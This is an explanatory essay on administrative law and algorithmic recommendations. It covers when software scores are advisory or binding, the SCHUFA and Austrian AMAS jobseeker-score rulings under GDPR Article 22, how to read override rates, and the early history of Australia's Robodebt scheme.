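# Advisory and Binding Algorithmic Recommendations in Administrative Decisions

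## What makes an algorithm's output advisory or binding

Public bodies make very large numbers of decisions about individuals, such as who receives a pension, how much tax a household owes and which parents a social worker visits, and many now use software for part of this work. Some programs apply fixed rules to a person's details, for instance to calculate a benefit from income and family size. Others use records of past cases to estimate how likely someone is to commit fraud, find a job or harm a child. In either case, the output is advisory if an official may lawfully reject it when making the decision, and binding if the official must adopt it or if it takes effect without an official.

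Legislators often make an algorithm's output advisory as a safeguard, because a mistake in a program can affect every file it handles, whereas a caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets only her own files wrong. An official who can reject the output is supposed to catch the mistake before it harms someone. The dispute over how well this works depends on fairly old distinctions in administrative law.

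### One benefit claim, from application to appeal

In an administrative decision, a public body fixes someone's legal position without needing that person's agreement. It may grant or refuse something, impose a penalty or demand money back. Suppose a woman applies for a housing allowance in a country with procedural rules like France's.

The law has to name someone who may decide a benefits claim before anyone looks at the claimant's income. A French authority can act only where a legal rule allows it to, and the rule generally names the authority, according to the Revue générale du droit's *Elaboration des actes administratifs unilatéraux* (2020), a chapter of a treatise on administrative law. If the rule names the director of the regional benefits office, the director is the decision-maker, the person who has the legal power to decide and must answer for the decision. If the wrong authority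 made the decision, a French judge must raise the point even when the claimant has not noticed it.

In principle, French law keeps powers with the authority to which it assigned them. But a director cannot personally sign every letter, so the law allows delegation under fairly strict conditions. A statute or regulation must provide for the delegation, the delegation must identify its subject and the parties, the authority must publish it, and it may cover only part of the director's powers.

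What the director hands over also matters. In a delegation of power, the power moves to another authority, and the director may not use it again without formally taking it back. In a delegation of signature, the director keeps the power and lets a particular caseworker exercise it. The director can step in at any time, and the arrangement ends when either of them leaves their post.

Our caseworker holds a delegation of signature. He checks the claimant's documents, sees a fraud score for her claim on his screen, and refuses the allowance. He must give reasons because anyone who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the allowance. Panthéon-Sorbonne's *L’édiction des actes administratifs unilatéraux* reproduces the provisions of the French code that impose this duty. If the law requires the claimant to ask the office to reconsider before she goes to court, the office must also give reasons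 for rejecting that internal appeal. She can then take the case to a judge.

Software has no obvious place in this chain. Authorities delegate power to other authorities, and people delegate signature to other people, but a program is neither an authority nor a person. So unless a statute provides otherwise, it seems that an algorithm's score can only inform the caseworker's decision. Ferrari Zumbini's comparative study of European and other legal systems, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), describes two statutes that do provide otherwise. Spain's Law 40/2015 attributes an act to the public authority even if no civil servant took a direct part in it. Austria's federal tax law treats an automated decision as approved by the competent authority if the authority's own IT system generated it.

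### Five degrees of legal weight

The law can give an algorithm's output several intermediate weights, between a score that no one has to read and a refusal that no person has seen. The table applies five of these weights to the housing claim.

| Legal weight | What the official may do | In the housing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Ignore the output | No rule mentions the fraud score, and the caseworker may close the window without reading it |
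| Advice to consider | Reject the output after taking it into account | A regulation obliges him to look at the score before he decides |
| Advice with reasons | Reject the output, but only in writing | He may pay a claim with a high score if he records why |
| Result to adopt | Nothing except adopt it | The software sets the amount, and he must put that amount in his letter |
| Result without an official | The official takes no part | The system calculates the amount, sends the letter and pays or refuses |

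An algorithm's output is advisory if it gives an official information, advice to consider or advice with reasons. It is binding if the official must adopt it or if no official is involved. Administrative lawyers developed most of these distinctions for human advisers, and their cases show where the boundaries are.

Information that an authority has no duty to obtain can still affect whether its decision is lawful. A French authority may ask for any opinion it finds useful, and may go ahead without waiting for the answer. But once it chooses to consult, it must do so properly. The mayor of Évreux set up a working group on the town's land-use plan, although no rule required one. Fewer than half of those convened came to its only meeting, and people who were not members took part. According to the Revue générale du droit, the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, held in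 1998 that these faults could have influenced the town council and that the decision adopting the draft plan was unlawful. By the same reasoning, a defective score that no one had to use might still make a decision unlawful if it influenced the official.

The treatise illustrates advice that an authority must consider with a case about land. French authorities must obtain a valuation from the state property service before they declare that an expropriation serves the public interest, but the valuation does not bind them. In the case, which the Conseil d'État decided in 1996, eleven years had passed between the valuation and the declaration, and both the planning rules and the price of land had changed. The court annulled the declaration because the authority should have requested a new valuation instead of relying on the old one.

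As a general rule, Italian public bodies must request a compulsory opinion but need not follow it (UNITE, *L'attività consultiva*, university lecture slides). Occhiena and Posteraro (2019), in *Pareri e attività consultiva della pubblica amministrazione*, describe such advice as preparation for a choice that someone else makes. They write that the deciding body may disregard the advice but must still include it in the reasons for its decision. Article 3 of Law 241/1990 requires reasons for almost every individual measure (text in Consiglio regionale della Toscana, *La motivazione degli atti amministrativi e degli atti normativi*).

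Under the same article, a decision may take its reasons from another administrative document to which it refers. This matters for software because an official who agrees with an opinion can simply cite it, while one who disagrees has to write an argument. A rule that requires written reasons only for rejecting an opinion strengthens this effect. It creates a useful record, but it also makes agreement easier for an official with a heavy caseload.

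When an official must follow an opinion, French lawyers call it an *avis conforme* and Italian lawyers call it a *parere vincolante*, a binding opinion. A French mayor, for example, generally cannot permit building work close to a listed monument unless the state's heritage architect agrees. When the architect objects, the mayor signs the refusal, but the architect has decided its substance. French law distinguishes this from ordinary consultation. In 2011, legislators allowed authorities to replace many compulsory consultations on regulations with an online consultation of the public, but excluded *avis conforme* procedures, as the French jurist Marie-Thérèse Viel notes.

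A decision made without an official has no close equivalent among human advisers, and the statutes that allow it are recent. Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, on condition that the case leaves no room for discretion or assessment. German legislators thus accept that a machine may decide where the rule and the facts permit only one answer, and they reserve discretion and assessment for officials.

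### Weight on paper and weight in practice

This scale describes what officials are allowed to do with an output, which may differ from what they do in practice. An override is an official's decision that departs from the algorithm's output, and the override rate is the share of cases in which this happens. An advisory system with an override rate near zero produces almost the same decisions as a binding one.

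A low override rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and officials override 20, a rate of 2 per cent. If all 20 overrides fall on wrong outputs, the officials have caught 40 per cent of the errors. If they override at random, they will on average catch one error and overturn 19 correct outputs. Good officials working with an accurate program may also have little to override. Public bodies can judge the safeguard only by independently checking a sample of cases to find out how often officials reject wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones.

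Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining the case. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) connects the two in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. He observes that a computer's recommendation can seem infallible, and cites earlier work that found officials often lack the time, context or skills to do more than approve a decision the software has prepared. He adds that officials may also follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

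These causes call for different remedies. Automation bias is a fault of judgment that can affect even an official who reads every page of the file. An official who thoroughly distrusts the program may still rubber-stamp its output if he has only four minutes per case. Training might help with automation bias, but it will not give officials more time. An official who follows the score to protect himself may be acting sensibly, given how his managers treat mistakes. He shares the blame with the software if he follows a wrong score, but carries it alone if he overrides a right one.

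Officials can also have discretion in practice when an algorithm's output is formally binding. An official who must adopt whatever the software calculates may still control what goes into the calculation. A caseworker who thinks the result is unjust can describe the claimant's circumstances differently and run the program again. No override appears in the statistics, even though the caseworker has changed the outcome.

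### The same problem without computers

English courts had rules against officials giving up their judgment long before officials used risk scores. Under the rule against fettering discretion, an official to whom Parliament has given a choice must make that choice in each case. The official may follow a policy, but not so rigidly that no argument could change the decision. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. The company had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company because the ministry was entitled to its threshold as long as it stayed willing to listen to a case for an exception.

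In the High Court case *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, the housing minister refused an application to dig for gravel on good farmland. His policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister had no objection, and the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because, although the housing minister held the legal power and had signed the letter, the agriculture minister had in substance made the decision. Much the same argument applies to an algorithm's score. An official who always follows an advisory output has arguably failed to use the power that the statute gave him. Ferrari Zumbini reports that English common law now takes a similar approach to software, requiring authorities not to rely blindly on machines and treating human oversight as part of the duty to act reasonably.

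The rule is hard to rely on in practice. A claimant must show that the official's mind was closed, but a file containing a score and a matching decision looks the same whether the official considered the case carefully or accepted the score without thought.

Fettering occurs when an official hands over more of a decision than he should. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the pressure to follow the advice came from the advice itself. The Endangered Species Act requires a federal agency whose project may harm a protected species to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which replies with a "biological opinion". In 1992 the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the Klamath irrigation scheme in California and Oregon, told the Service that the scheme might affect two endangered species of fish. The Service concluded that the scheme was likely to threaten their survival and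 proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs. The Bureau said it would comply. Two irrigation districts and the operators of two ranches, who stood to lose water, then sued the Service.

The Government replied that they had sued the wrong defendant, because the Bureau kept the final say over the water and any injury would come from its decision, not from the opinion. A unanimous Court disagreed. Justice Scalia wrote that the opinion has an "advisory function" in theory but "a powerful coercive effect" in reality.

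He gave several grounds for this. An agency that departs from a biological opinion must put its reasons on record, which would ordinarily require studies of species and habitats outside its expertise. The Government itself conceded that agencies very rarely go ahead with something the Service considers likely to put a species in jeopardy. Departing from the opinion also carried a legal risk, because the opinion's statement of conditions worked as a permit. An agency that kept to the conditions could lawfully harm some of the fish, but one that ignored them acted "at its own peril". So did its staff, who faced fines of up to $50,000 and a year in prison if they knowingly broke the Act.

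The Court was deciding only whether the ranchers could bring their case at all, at a stage where a plaintiff has to show relatively little, and it accepted that the Bureau was technically free to disregard the opinion. But the judgment establishes that a person can trace an injury to an adviser whose advice has a "determinative or coercive effect upon the action of someone else", even if the other party is legally free to reject the advice and acts last. The EU's Court of Justice faced a related question about a credit score in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023.

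The Bureau's managers may have understood the opinion perfectly well and followed it because the alternative was expensive and dangerous. Their compliance was not automation bias or rubber-stamping. Few caseworkers risk prison for overriding a score, but the other pressures on the Bureau apply to them fairly well, above all the duty to justify a departure and the lack of expertise to do it. A caseworker who must explain in writing why a statistical model is wrong about a claimant is in much the same position as the Bureau, which would have had to explain why the biologists were wrong about the fish.

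The same Act requires the Secretary of the Interior to consider economic impact when he designates protected habitat, but leaves him considerable freedom over the result. The Government argued that this freedom meant courts could not hear the ranchers' complaint about economic impact. The Court answered that discretion over the final decision does not include discretion to skip the steps that lead to it. Likewise, an official may reject advice he has to consider, but he breaks the law if he never considers it.

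### What advisory status is supposed to achieve

The argument that advisory status limits harm at scale has three parts. Officials work slowly, so a faulty program harms fewer people before somebody notices. Officials also catch some of the program's errors. Finally, a named person answers for each decision, which gives that person a reason to be careful and gives the claimant someone to challenge.

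Slowness is the least flattering of these and the easiest to overlook. An official who spends twenty minutes on each file finishes about two dozen in a working day, which limits how many decisions her office can complete even if she never spots a mistake. A program that issues decisions by itself has no comparable limit. But her slowness depends partly on her judgment, since she spends the twenty minutes examining the file. If she starts to rubber-stamp, most of the delay disappears along with the scrutiny.

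If review by officials protects people mainly by slowing decisions down, a public body could get much the same benefit by capping the number of automated adverse decisions each day (those that refuse, reduce, penalise or demand repayment), without officials reading anything. If review matters more for catching errors, officials need time, access to facts that the program lacks and a realistic chance of being right when they disagree with it. They would also have to override wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones. Otherwise, an advisory system would do very little except delay decisions.

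A legal system can hold someone accountable for a decision that nobody looked at, as the Spanish and Austrian rules on automated acts show. Ferrari Zumbini finds that the systems in her study all hold the head of the authority or the delegated official accountable as if that person had made the decision, and treat a fault in the algorithm as an administrative error that can lead to annulment or compensation. A claimant can therefore have somebody to sue even when the output is binding. Advisory status adds a person who saw the case beforehand and could have decided it differently. Whether being named makes that person more careful in practice is an empirical question. Zuiderveen Borgesius's observation about officials who shelter behind the computer suggests that responsibility can also push them towards following the output.

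Human review delays rightful payments as well as wrongful refusals, and a claimant who cannot pay her rent may care more about when the decision comes than about who signed it. Authorities adopt these systems largely to process many cases quickly and to reduce the influence of officials' personal biases. According to Ferrari Zumbini, English common law does not require an employee to check each decision made in bulk, provided the authority samples the decisions, controls their quality or at least offers an appeal to a human being. Italy's Law 132/2025 is more demanding. It directs public bodies to use AI to shorten their procedures but keeps the individual official solely responsible for the resulting measure. An official who takes that responsibility seriously has to read the file, which uses up some of the time the software saved.

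## Jobseeker scores in Austria and Poland, and when advice counts as a decision

A public body that wants to keep the time its software saves has a reason to leave the official in the procedure but have them spend less time reading each case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, bears on this. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision counts as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in making it.

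In December 2023 two courts considered whether the rule also covers an output that someone else may lawfully reject. The first case was about a bank loan and the second about help for unemployed people.

### What Article 22 forbids

The preamble to the GDPR gives an example of a solely automated decision, in which a website refuses a credit application without any human intervention. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone's work, health, finances or reliability, for example. An organisation may make solely automated decisions only when it needs the decision for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights, or when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result. They can also demand meaningful information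 about the logic involved.

The scope of Article 22 therefore depends largely on the word "solely". A benefits office that issues refusals automatically will generally need a law that authorises this. If having a clerk approve each refusal with a click takes the refusals outside Article 22, the office no longer needs that law and no longer owes claimants those safeguards, although nothing has changed for them. A very broad reading of the article would also be awkward, because officials consult a computer before almost every decision.

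### The refused loan

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the *SCHUFA* judgment, concerns a woman, called OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA had supplied the lender with negative information about her. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates the probability that someone will, for instance, repay a loan from how a group of people with similar characteristics has behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the individual factors or their weights. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

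The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court considered three conditions in Article 22. First, there must be a decision, a broad concept that the Court held can include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and this condition was met because SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. On this condition, the Court relied on the premise that the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The Court therefore treated the score itself as a decision.

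The Court did not have to ask how much thought bank employees put into each refusal, because it had treated the score as the decision, and no one at the bank helped produce the score. The bank's conduct mattered only as evidence of how much the score affected people.

The Court's main reason was the risk of circumvention. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by leaving that decision to its customers. OQ would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Bennett v. Spear*, when it let ranchers sue an adviser whose opinions other agencies very rarely went against.

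The judgment leaves the test rather loose. The Wiesbaden court found, without giving a figure, that banks refused applicants with poor scores in "almost all cases", and the Court of Justice took this as given. The finding covers only poor scores, and banks may well have turned down many people with good ones. The Court did not say whether refusals in 80 per cent of such cases would be enough. It also did not ask whether the banks were right to refuse, so an accurate score can apparently count as a decision as easily as an inaccurate one.

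The wording also differs between languages. The English text has "draws strongly" in some places and "determining role" in another, while the German text, which Austrian judges work from, uses *maßgeblich* for both. That word is closer to "decisive". A lender can draw strongly on an applicant's salary, savings and credit score at the same time, but it is harder to see how all three could be decisive.

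Even if the score counted as a decision, it could be lawful if a national law authorised it. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to examine whether Germany's provision on scoring did this. They had serious doubts, because the provision regulates the use of a score but not its production.

### Austria's score for jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), produced its own score and acted on it. It began developing the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), or "labour market opportunities assistance system", in 2016, and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) treats AMAS as part of a wider reliance on automated systems to make administration more efficient and objective.

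AMAS estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, lists ten inputs: age group, sex, group of countries, education, health impairment, care responsibilities, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the case with the AMS. According to the news agency report *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* (VOL.AT), the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, later described the method as regression, a standard statistical technique that gives each characteristic a weight.

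Some of the weights caused a public dispute. Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled* reports that one version of the model gave fewer points to women, disabled people and people over 30, and deducted further points from women with children but not from men with children. The AMS could reply that a forecast should reflect even unfair behaviour by employers, and a lower estimate for mothers may be accurate if employers hire fewer of them. But expected discrimination is a poor reason to give someone less help, and an adviser who corrected for it would be overriding a statistically accurate score.

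The program sorted jobseekers into three groups, with high, medium and low prospects. The court's summary of the facts does not give the cut-offs between them, although the cut-offs determined how many people fell into each group. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article on a marketing news site, describes what each group meant:

| Prospects | Support |
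|---|---|
| High | Emphasis on quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive support, with all services available |
| Low | Access to 90–95 per cent of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training |

The AMS meant to spend most on the middle group, so a jobseeker could lose support if the program rated her prospects too high or too low. A rating that was too high would be easy to miss, because she would be unlikely to complain about being told that her prospects were good.

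Advisers could learn things that AMAS could not take into account, such as a jobseeker's motivation, debts, addiction, housing and capacity to help herself. The program also recorded education at only three levels (compulsory schooling, an apprenticeship or a school-leaving diploma), so it apparently could not distinguish a nurse's further training from an engineer's degree. An adviser therefore had a realistic chance of being right when she disagreed with the program.

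Under AMS guidelines, advisers had to discuss the result with the jobseeker and then settle on a support strategy. If the jobseeker saw her prospects differently, the adviser had to record this in the support agreement. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration, lists other safeguards, including training against bias, an ombuds office and an instruction to treat the score as a second opinion. Formally, the AMAS score was advice that advisers had to consider but could reject.

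### The ban and the first appeal

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using AMAS from the following January unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It found that the statute governing the AMS described its tasks only in general terms and did not authorise profiling, which in the authority's view created new information about a person beyond the data she had supplied. It also found that AMAS made automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but it considered that the guidelines did not bind the AMS itself and that nobody could review whether the AMS followed them. It also could not rule out that advisers would sometimes rely on the score alone.

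The Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against federal authorities, annulled the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. Under the guidelines, advisers had to discuss the score, document objections and make the final decision, and the AMS had trained its staff accordingly. The court accepted this as sufficient without examining how advisers used the scores in practice.

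The authority had warned that advisers might adopt the scores routinely because the AMS had shortened its consultations. The court replied that whether the AMS prevented improper use was a separate question from whether the processing was lawful, and that it had to decide only whether the processing was lawful. It thus treated routine adoption of the scores as misuse of an advisory system. Routine adoption could equally be evidence that the system was never really advisory, which is roughly the view the Court of Justice took of credit scores three years later.

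### The Supreme Administrative Court's test

The authority appealed. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the *SCHUFA* judgment and ruled two weeks after it, on 21 December 2023. The court rejected the authority's first ground, finding that the law described the tasks of the AMS and listed the data it could use, and that jobseekers could foresee that the AMS would use those data to assess their prospects.

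The authority did better on Article 22. The court held that the AMAS score would itself be an automated decision if it was decisive for placing a jobseeker in one of the three groups and this had a legal or similarly significant effect on her, even though the adviser had the right to make the final decision. The lender in *SCHUFA* also had the final decision, and the separation between a score and the decision that follows it may be purely formal.

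The court then explained why guidelines and training were not enough. They might show that advisers did not place people in groups exclusively because of the score, but they did not rule out that the score was still decisive. For example, an adviser could read the file, talk to the jobseeker for ten minutes and still adopt the program's group every time. The result would be the same as if the program had decided alone.

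To decide the point, the court needed to know which other factors advisers took into account and to what extent, and what procedure the AMS had laid down for using the score. The lower court had never established these facts, so the court quashed the 2020 judgment and sent the case back for a hearing. It saw nothing in the employment service statute that would authorise an automated decision. If the score proved decisive, the AMS would need some other sufficiently clear legal basis.

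Extending the *SCHUFA* test to an employment office seems justified, since a single authority can also split a decision into an automated stage and a signature, which creates the same risk of circumvention. The case is weaker than it was against SCHUFA, though. The Court of Justice was worried about an arrangement with three parties, in which the lender could not explain a score that another company had calculated, whereas the AMS knew how its own program worked and could have explained it to a jobseeker directly.

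### The 2025 ruling on advisers' powers

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found for the AMS again, this time discussing the role of advisers in much more detail. According to PPC Land, it held that advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their prospects and were authorised, or even obliged, to depart from the score when their own assessment differed. Advisers could read an explanation of how the program had classified someone and, if they doubted it, ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check its plausibility. The software could not later overwrite an adviser's correction. The AMS also tracked corrections so that managers could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the program's results.

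The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without exercising their discretion. The court replied that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by the EU's agency for living and working conditions, also attributes the ruling to the advisers' power to override the program.

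This is better evidence than the court had in 2020, because a power to reject a score is little use to an adviser who cannot see how the program reached it. A correction that the software later reversed would be even less useful. Still, nearly all of the evidence describes what advisers could do. Only the monitoring would have recorded what they did, and PPC Land's account of the ruling contains no override rate.

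The court was also judging a system that had never become compulsory and no longer existed. Kopf told the press that the ban had forced the AMS to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, which destroyed almost all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros. He said the AMS would not revive it. His account contradicts Eurofound, which writes that the ruling supports the tool's continued use, and PPC Land, which describes a pilot that carried on after the ban, but he was in the best position to know. Some advisers had worked with the scores in a pilot that began at the end of 2018, but any record of their corrections may well have been deleted too.

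With so little evidence about advisers' conduct, the result depended heavily on who had to prove what. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *SCHUFA* that an organisation that processes personal data must be able to show that it does so lawfully. On that view, the AMS had to show that its advisers exercised judgment, and a lack of signs that they did not would be a weak substitute. The AMS could fairly reply that the authority had prevented it from collecting this evidence by stopping the system before its national launch. Everyone would probably have learned more from a limited trial that recorded every score and correction than from five years of litigation.

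### A concrete decision about a particular person

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof restated its test on 11 June 2026 in a case about a private credit agency. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. Two years later he asked the agency about the data it held on him, and the data protection authority held that the agency should have explained its automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court agreed. It found that a poor score could lead a retailer to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and that the score was a decisive factor in how retailers dealt with customers.

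The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the lower court's ruling. It repeated that a score is an automated decision if it decisively guides someone else's action and so significantly affects the person concerned. But the lower court had found only that this could happen. It had not established that any retailer had made a particular decision about this man, or that the score had influenced such a decision. A general finding that retailers rely on such scores was not enough to establish either point.

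The requirement makes sense for a right to information, since there must be something to explain. But it puts the individual in an awkward position, because he has to show that the score was decisive before he is entitled to learn how it worked, and the retailer, which knows why it refused him, may have no reason to help. The Court of Justice had adopted its broad reading of "decision" partly so that people could obtain such explanations.

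The ruling offers less guidance on cases like AMAS, in which a regulator acts before launch. When the regulator acted, no adviser had yet placed anyone in a group under the compulsory system, so there was no concrete decision to examine. If courts required such a decision in these cases too, a regulator could step in only after people had lost support. The 2023 judgment addressed the more general question of how the AMS meant to use the score and how much else would count, which better suits a preventive ban.

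### Polish profiling and the meaning of a low override rate

Poland's employment offices also used software to sort unemployed people into profiles that affected the help they received. Clerks could change a profile but reportedly did so very rarely. The Constitutional Tribunal later ruled against the scheme, and Poland has ended it.

The Polish clerks had the same kind of formal power as AMS advisers and seem hardly to have used it. Their low override rate does not prove that what the Austrian data protection authority feared happened in Poland, though that may well be the right explanation. Suppose three offices each handle 10,000 jobseekers, and officials in each override 100 outputs, or 1 per cent.

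| Office | Wrong outputs | Overrides of wrong outputs | Overrides of correct outputs | Wrong results afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| C | 2,000 | 20 | 80 | 2,060 |

Officials in office A catch every error. Those in office B are right whenever they intervene but miss 95 per cent of the errors. Those in office C would do less damage if they never intervened.

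An audit of the outputs would show the minimum rate at which officials made mistakes. If auditors find that 20 per cent of outputs are wrong and officials override only 1 per cent, then officials have adopted wrong outputs in at least 19 per cent of cases, even if every override was correct. If officials instead override 30 per cent of outputs and only 10 per cent are wrong, they have rejected correct outputs in at least 20 per cent of cases. A high override rate can therefore be evidence of bad judgment, although it does show that officials feel free to disagree.

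A wrong output from a score like AMAS needs careful definition. If the program gives a woman a 30 per cent chance of finding work and she finds it, that does not make the estimate wrong, because three in ten such people should find work. Auditors can test the probabilities only across groups. Even then, the support may have changed the outcome, since someone who was refused training might have found a job with it. It is easier to look for errors of fact, such as a missing qualification, or to ask experienced advisers which group they would have chosen after a full interview.

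The legal test concerns the score's influence on the decision, not its accuracy. Two advisers may both agree with the program in 98 per cent of cases. One reaches her own view first and then finds that it matches the program's result, while the other accepts whatever result the program gives. Only the second lets the score decide, but this difference does not show up in their override rates, which are the same.

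An employment office could run an experiment to find out whether advisers agree with the score or defer to it. It would randomly assign cases to advisers who can see the score and advisers who cannot, then compare how often each set of advisers chooses a different group from the program. Suppose advisers who cannot see the score disagree with it in 25 per cent of cases, and those who can see it disagree in 2 per cent. Advisers who see the score then apparently follow it in about 23 of every 25 cases in which they would otherwise have disagreed, and it would be hard to describe the score as one factor among several. If the advisers who cannot see it disagreed in only 3 per cent of cases, the same override rate of 2 per cent would mostly reflect genuine agreement.

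With 500 cases in each sample, the office could measure the first difference to within about 4 percentage points. It would need several thousand to distinguish 3 per cent from 2 per cent reliably. The experiment would not show that the advisers were wrong to change their minds, since the program may have detected a pattern they had missed. But under *SCHUFA* the question is how far the score determines the result, and the experiment comes closer to measuring that than any evidence the Austrian courts had.

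An overall override rate can also obscure differences between groups. If the program places 1,000 of 10,000 jobseekers in the low group and advisers move 100 of them up, the override rate is 1 per cent overall but 10 per cent among the people who stood to lose access to expensive training. For a rule that protects people against harmful decisions, the rate among adverse outputs is more useful, and courts should probably ask for it first. The Wiesbaden court's finding about banks likewise covered only insufficient scores.

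Monitoring can also distort the figures. The AMS sensibly planned to watch for advisers who routinely accepted the scores. But an adviser who knows that her manager counts corrections can protect herself by making a few, most easily in borderline cases where the choice of group matters little. Her record would then look more independent even though her judgment hadn't improved.

No particular override rate proves that officials have real discretion, but courts can still settle extreme cases without one. If officials lack the authority to depart from a score, cannot see the facts behind it or have only two minutes per file, the score will almost certainly be decisive. If officials have the authority, information and time, as AMS advisers apparently did, that shows only that they could have judged independently.

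The legal categories do not help much with these intermediate cases. *When is a decision automated?* argues that current definitions fit poorly with systems that assist officials without replacing them, and proposes a taxonomy to identify the fundamental rights at stake in each kind of system. Such a taxonomy might soften an odd feature of the present rule. People may gain the full protection of Article 22, including a right to human intervention, when a score decides 95 per cent of cases, but none of it when the score sways 40 per cent, even though the program chose the result for many of them. Some newer statutes try to address this by defining how much human involvement a decision needs.

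## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system after staff checks were removed

The Austrian and Polish employment offices kept an official in every case, though people disagreed about how much that official contributed. Australia's Department of Human Services and Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency removed officials from much of the procedure. Both agencies used software to find people who had been overpaid benefits, and the software issued repayment demands that no staff member had considered. Staff at both agencies had previously done this work, so we can compare decisions made with and without them, although the comparison is less precise than it appears.

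### How Australian officers checked a mismatch

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits through a program called Centrelink. The amount depended on a recipient's self-reported income in each fortnight. To find people who had underreported their income, the department compared these reports with the yearly earnings that employers had declared to the tax office. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), reported roughly 300,000 mismatches a year in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. The department could investigate only about 20,000 of them, so it ranked the mismatches by risk and gave officers the most suspicious ones.

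An officer then asked the recipient for payslips, according to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. If these did not arrive or did not settle the matter, he generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. He then entered the earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator. The department's guidelines let him spread a yearly total evenly across the period only if he had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures, and warned that doing so could make a debt too high or too low.

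A mismatch was therefore advisory. It gave the officer a reason to open a file, which he could close once the payslips explained the difference.

The shortage of officers also focused their work on the mismatches most likely to involve a large overpayment, because they could take only one in fifteen. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later concluded that these files had probably yielded most of the money that recipients owed. Anyone who planned to work through the other 280,000 mismatches a year should therefore have expected weaker cases and smaller debts. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints the overview of the Commission's report.

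### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

In early 2015 the department proposed to review every mismatch since the 2010–11 tax year. Its new online system, which journalists named Robodebt, sent a letter automatically and left the recipient to explain the difference on a website. The department stopped asking employers for payroll records. If the recipient did not respond or left gaps, the program filled in the missing income with averages from the tax data, calculated a debt and could add a 10 per cent fee. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

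The department tested the website on about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and opened it fully in September. Soon the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of files that officers used to examine in a year.

The ratio of 52 compares the old rate with a peak that the department did not sustain. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives 220,439 reviews for the first online version, 681,292 for its successor, which began in early 2017, and 247,459 for the last version, which began in October 2018.

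| Period | Volume | Multiple of the old yearly rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Officers' investigations before 2015 | about 20,000 a year | 1 |
| Manual version of the new method, from July 2015 | 100,000 in about a year | 5 |
| Letters at the peak | 20,000 a week | 52 |
| Reviews planned for 2016–17 | 783,000 | 39 |
| All online versions, September 2016 to November 2019 | about 1.15 million | about 18 a year on average |

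Even the lower average is a very large increase. At the old pace, officers would have needed 57 years to complete the same number of reviews.

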